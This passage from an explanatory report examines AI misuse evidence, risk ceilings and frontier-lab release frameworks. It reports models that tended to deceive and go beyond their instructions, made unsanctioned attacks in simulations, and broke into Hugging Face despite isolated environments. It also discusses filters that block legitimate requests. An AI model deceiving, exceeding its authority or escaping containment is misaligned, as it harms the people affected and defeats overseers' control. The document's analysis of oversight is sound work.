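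Detection and publication can skew a company's record of misuse in opposite directions. Suppose 900 amateurs and 100 professionals misuse a chatbot, and the company catches half of the amateurs but only one in ten professionals. It catches 450 amateurs and ten professionals, so professionals make up about 2% of its cases although they are 10% of the offenders. If it then publishes all ten professional cases and the five most interesting amateur ones, professionals make up two thirds of its report. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable and new. They are good evidence of what people can do with AI, but readers can't use them to estimate how often people do it.

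Google's evidence has different gaps. It draws partly on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, which can reveal attackers who never used a Google product, but only after someone has noticed the break-in. Otto reports that the automated tools sacrificed stealth for speed, leaving conspicuous traces. Investigators may therefore find such attacks more easily than quieter ones in which AI played a smaller part. Both companies also have a commercial interest in how their reports are received. Google sells security services, and WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its findings.

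Only one misuse case in Anthropic's report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, attackers may have found older models good enough, or some may have used the newer models without getting caught. The lack of other cases isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The reply that misuse may go unseen is much more persuasive for some harms than for others. Spies depend on secrecy and propagandists have good reason to hide their use of AI, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare. An attack that killed more than 50 people would almost certainly become public, although investigators might never learn that AI had helped. The scholars' skepticism is therefore harder to dismiss for attacks on that scale, at least as a description of the past.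 It is a weaker guide to what later models will make possible, and no event has yet tested the Belfer Center's predictions about a first major attack.

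## From an anticipated harm to a release decision

A company that has found a possible harm can release the system anyway, limit it, delay it, redesign it or abandon it. Suppose the pharmacy's red team finds that the chatbot sometimes reorders a drug after a customer has described a dangerous side effect. If the fault is rare and a pharmacist checks every order, the company might release the chatbot and monitor it. If pharmacists check orders at only ten branches, it could start with those. It could wait a month while engineers repair the fault, or remove the reordering function. If nobody can make reordering safe and the chatbot is of little use without it, the company should probably abandon the project.

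### Two decision rules

Suppose a developer has a model that repairs flaws in software but could also help attackers. The developer could choose the option whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by the most. Or it could set a ceiling on the chance of a catastrophe, here 1 in 10,000 a year, and reject any option above it regardless of benefit. The invented figures below cover the first year, in millions of dollars, and assume a catastrophe would cost $100 billion.

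| Option | Benefit | Ordinary harm | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Net benefit | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 2,000 | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,600 | No |
| Release to 50 vetted organizations | 100 | 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 91 | Yes |
| Delay six months to add filters | 900 | 100 | 1 in 12,500 | 8 | 792 | Yes |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

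Release to everyone has the largest net benefit, but the ceiling rules it out. The delay has the largest net benefit of the remaining options.

A critic of the ceiling can point out that the delay gives up $808 million in net benefit while reducing the expected loss from catastrophe by only $92 million. A defender can reply that the victims of a catastrophe may be people who got none of the benefit, and that later profits cannot undo deaths. The comparison also depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which could be badly wrong. Release to everyone would do more harm than good if the true chance were above 1.7%, or 17 times the estimate. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so a 17-fold error is plausible.

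A developer who sets a ceiling on risk still needs a good estimate. The estimated risk of the delayed release is only a fifth below the ceiling, so the true risk would exceed it if the estimate were slightly too low. A developer therefore needs a safety margin. Risks that are each within the ceiling for a single product can also add up to a large total. If 20 developers each accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 500 a year if the risks are independent.

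### When growth alone changes the answer

If a system's failure rate stays the same, its benefits and harms may grow together, and comparing them will keep favoring growth. Suppose the developer in the example expands from 50 vetted organizations to 500, and every figure grows tenfold. The net benefit rises from $91 million to $910 million. But the chance of catastrophe rises to 1 in 2,000, five times the ceiling, although no single organization has become more dangerous. For small risks, the largest acceptable number of users is roughly:

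ceiling ÷ yearly risk per user = (1/10,000) ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 100

Growth can also make a system's harms outweigh its benefits when people have to follow up on its output. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot refers one conversation in 100 to a pharmacist, and the pharmacists can answer 500 referrals a day. They can keep up at 40,000 conversations a day. At 60,000, they get 100 more referrals a day than they can answer, so customers with urgent symptoms wait, even though the chatbot's replies are as good as before.

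An approval should therefore state how much use it covers and what will reopen the decision. The pharmacy might approve up to 45,000 conversations a day, with a review at 40,000. A new model, a new function or a confirmed dangerous answer should also trigger a review. Someone has to monitor each trigger and have the authority to act on it. Where use could grow very quickly, an automatic cap is safer than a review meeting, because a monthly review could have missed the whole surge in Grok's images.

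### What the law requires and officials advise

The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to estimate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers must keep doing this throughout the system's life. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

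Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to test their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale harms), and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Each company that signs it defines levels of risk in advance and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, in effect setting its own limit. Signatories also send regulators a report on each model and must update it if the model's abilities or uses change materially.

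OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its duties in the EU and California. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reassesses its model reports every six months and revises them when a model's capabilities or its connections to other products change. Neither trigger is based on the number of users. The AI Act, however, presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market, which counts toward classifying it as a systemic risk.

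American guidance on misuse is voluntary. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It advises developers to anticipate misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and make sure that risk is under control before release. It also advises them to collect and respond to reports of misuse after release, and to tell the public about the risks. The draft sets no numerical limit on risk, so a developer that follows it would still have to choose its own rule for deciding whether to release a model.

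### How companies turn threat models into thresholds

Because few companies can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, most assess a model's abilities instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat, identifies an ability that would make it much more serious, and requires safeguards once a model has that ability. For biological and chemical weapons, one threat is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known agent. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The fixed date is sensible because comparing each new model with its latest rival could make every one look harmless.

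OpenAI's "Critical" threshold marks abilities that could create a new kind of threat, and requires safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's framework covers only part of what a red team might find. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Blockport, the threshold in the framework for the EU and California is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also tracks an ability most closely only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy and overloaded institutions would rarely qualify, so companies need other ways to stop a release when its harms would accumulate over time.

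OpenAI reached its first Critical threshold in 2026. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by September 1 that the model met the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical abilities. A threshold without a specified response can still make a company pause, but it delays the hardest decision until the product is finished or nearly finished.

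Anthropic has moved away from fixed responses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. A complete rewrite in February 2026 introduced public safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of the company's released models. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. That leaves more to the company's judgment, although a trust that helps oversee Anthropic can now request outside review of the reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

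Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protections. Since its 2025 revision, the framework has also described how the company explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels in some areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as an improvement but calls the section on governance thin and outside accountability limited.

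METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 policies it compared. These conditions constrain a company only if somebody can tell when a model has met them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. They would use it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

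Attackers need a working exploit, but defenders can often repair a flaw without one. If Mythos Preview was mainly better at exploitation, a full release might have helped attackers more than defenders, which would support Anthropic's decision. It would also make the benefit of Project Glasswing less certain, since defenders presumably wanted the model largely to find flaws. Both decision rules require an estimate of how likely a serious attack would have been after a full release, which the review can't provide because it measured abilities.

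The limit on models of this class lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released another model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. In effect, the company had limited the first model while it redesigned the safeguards for the next.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did badly when the company tested its alignment. Compared with earlier models, it had a stronger tendency to deceive and was more likely to go beyond its instructions to get a task done.

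The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the kinds of tests OpenAI ran on the previous model. They covered whether the model obeyed restrictions and warnings, whether it deceived users about code, and how it behaved in realistic workplaces. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research ran external tests. OpenAI probably ran similar tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the press accounts give neither its scores nor the pass mark.

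They also leave the decision rule unclear. Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a ceiling. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also reports that OpenAI needed to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorized behavior, which sounds more like weighing benefit against harm.

Restricting the model to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would have been a poor remedy, because the danger came from what the model might do without being asked. Capability thresholds don't fully cover this danger either, because they concern what a model can do, and the tests found a problem with its tendencies. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

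When OpenAI shelved the new model, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed in use. Jackson notes that the UK institute had just found that this model made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company that holds back an upgrade should also ask whether the version it already sells would pass the same test. OpenAI kept the base model for further work, so the outcome was closer to a redesign than to abandonment. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

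A decision at release can also come too late. In July, before GPT-6 Astra's release, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI concluded isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Companies therefore need to decide whether to train and test a model, as well as whether to sell it.

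### From "foreseeable" to "should have prevented"

After a predictable harm, critics often conclude that the developer should have prevented it. That conclusion depends on four premises, which are much easier to defend for Grok's sexualized images than for the large number of AI-written reports sent to the curl project.

| Premise | Grok's images | Reports to curl |
|---|---|---|
| A competent analyst could have predicted the harm before release | Yes, people had used "nudify" tools for years | Probably, though few would have expected good reports to cause more work than bad ones |
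| The developer could have reduced it | Yes, X introduced much of the block within about two weeks | Partly, by limiting how fast its own tool sent reports |
| The reduction would have been worth its cost | Yes, hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger's photograph | Less clear, because the reports also led to repairs |
| The duty fell on this developer | Yes, X and xAI controlled the feature and the platform | Many developers and users shared it |

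If all four premises are true, the developer should have taken the precaution, although even a reasonable safeguard might not have prevented the harm.

The premise about prediction is easy to abuse. After an accident, almost any harm looks obvious, and a list of 500 possible harms will probably include the one that happened. If courts relied on such lists, a company would be legally safer never writing one. A fairer test is what a competent analyst would have found and how seriously they would have taken it, because a company then gains nothing by refusing to look.

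### Objections to holding back a release

Precautions can harm legitimate users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 90 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That ratio might be acceptable when the filter guards against help with a biological weapon but far too high when it guards against spam. Developers can reduce the harm by sending doubtful requests to a weaker model or giving vetted researchers wider access. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to judge applicants for such access by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. These measures help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, so some of the harm to legitimate users remains.

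A developer may also make the marginal-risk argument that holding back a model achieves nothing if customers and attackers can use a rival's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions slow a race to the bottom, but companies could still weaken their protections little by little in response to one another. When a model is ahead of its rivals, delaying its release by even a few months gives defenders time to repair flaws.

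Commercial pressure can distort the analysis. GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it alone. Skeptics suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson replies that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns. Analysts can sometimes prevail over commercial interests, as they did here, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they fail to.

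One protection is to set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, so that people can't quietly move it afterward. Another is outside review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its outside assessors. Governments can also intervene. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. Officials have less at stake in a product's sales than its maker does, but they have their own political interests and often depend on the company for information.

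Publishing an analysis could also help attackers. A good threat model identifies the step where most attempts fail, which an attacker would like to know. Even announcing a fix can help them, as curl's maintainers found when each announcement prompted people to look for similar flaws. But if a company keeps everything secret, other developers may repeat its mistakes, and outsiders can't tell a careful decision from a careless one.

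A company can avoid much of this problem by publishing the kind of harm, the estimated risk, the pass mark and the decision, while showing the attack steps and safeguard weaknesses only to regulators and outside assessors. It can publish more once it has repaired a flaw, but if people have already downloaded the model, publishing the details may remain dangerous for as long as they use it. A company may also call embarrassing material hazardous, so someone outside it should see the full version and be free to say whether the omissions change the conclusion. METR had a right of this kind when Anthropic redacted its report.
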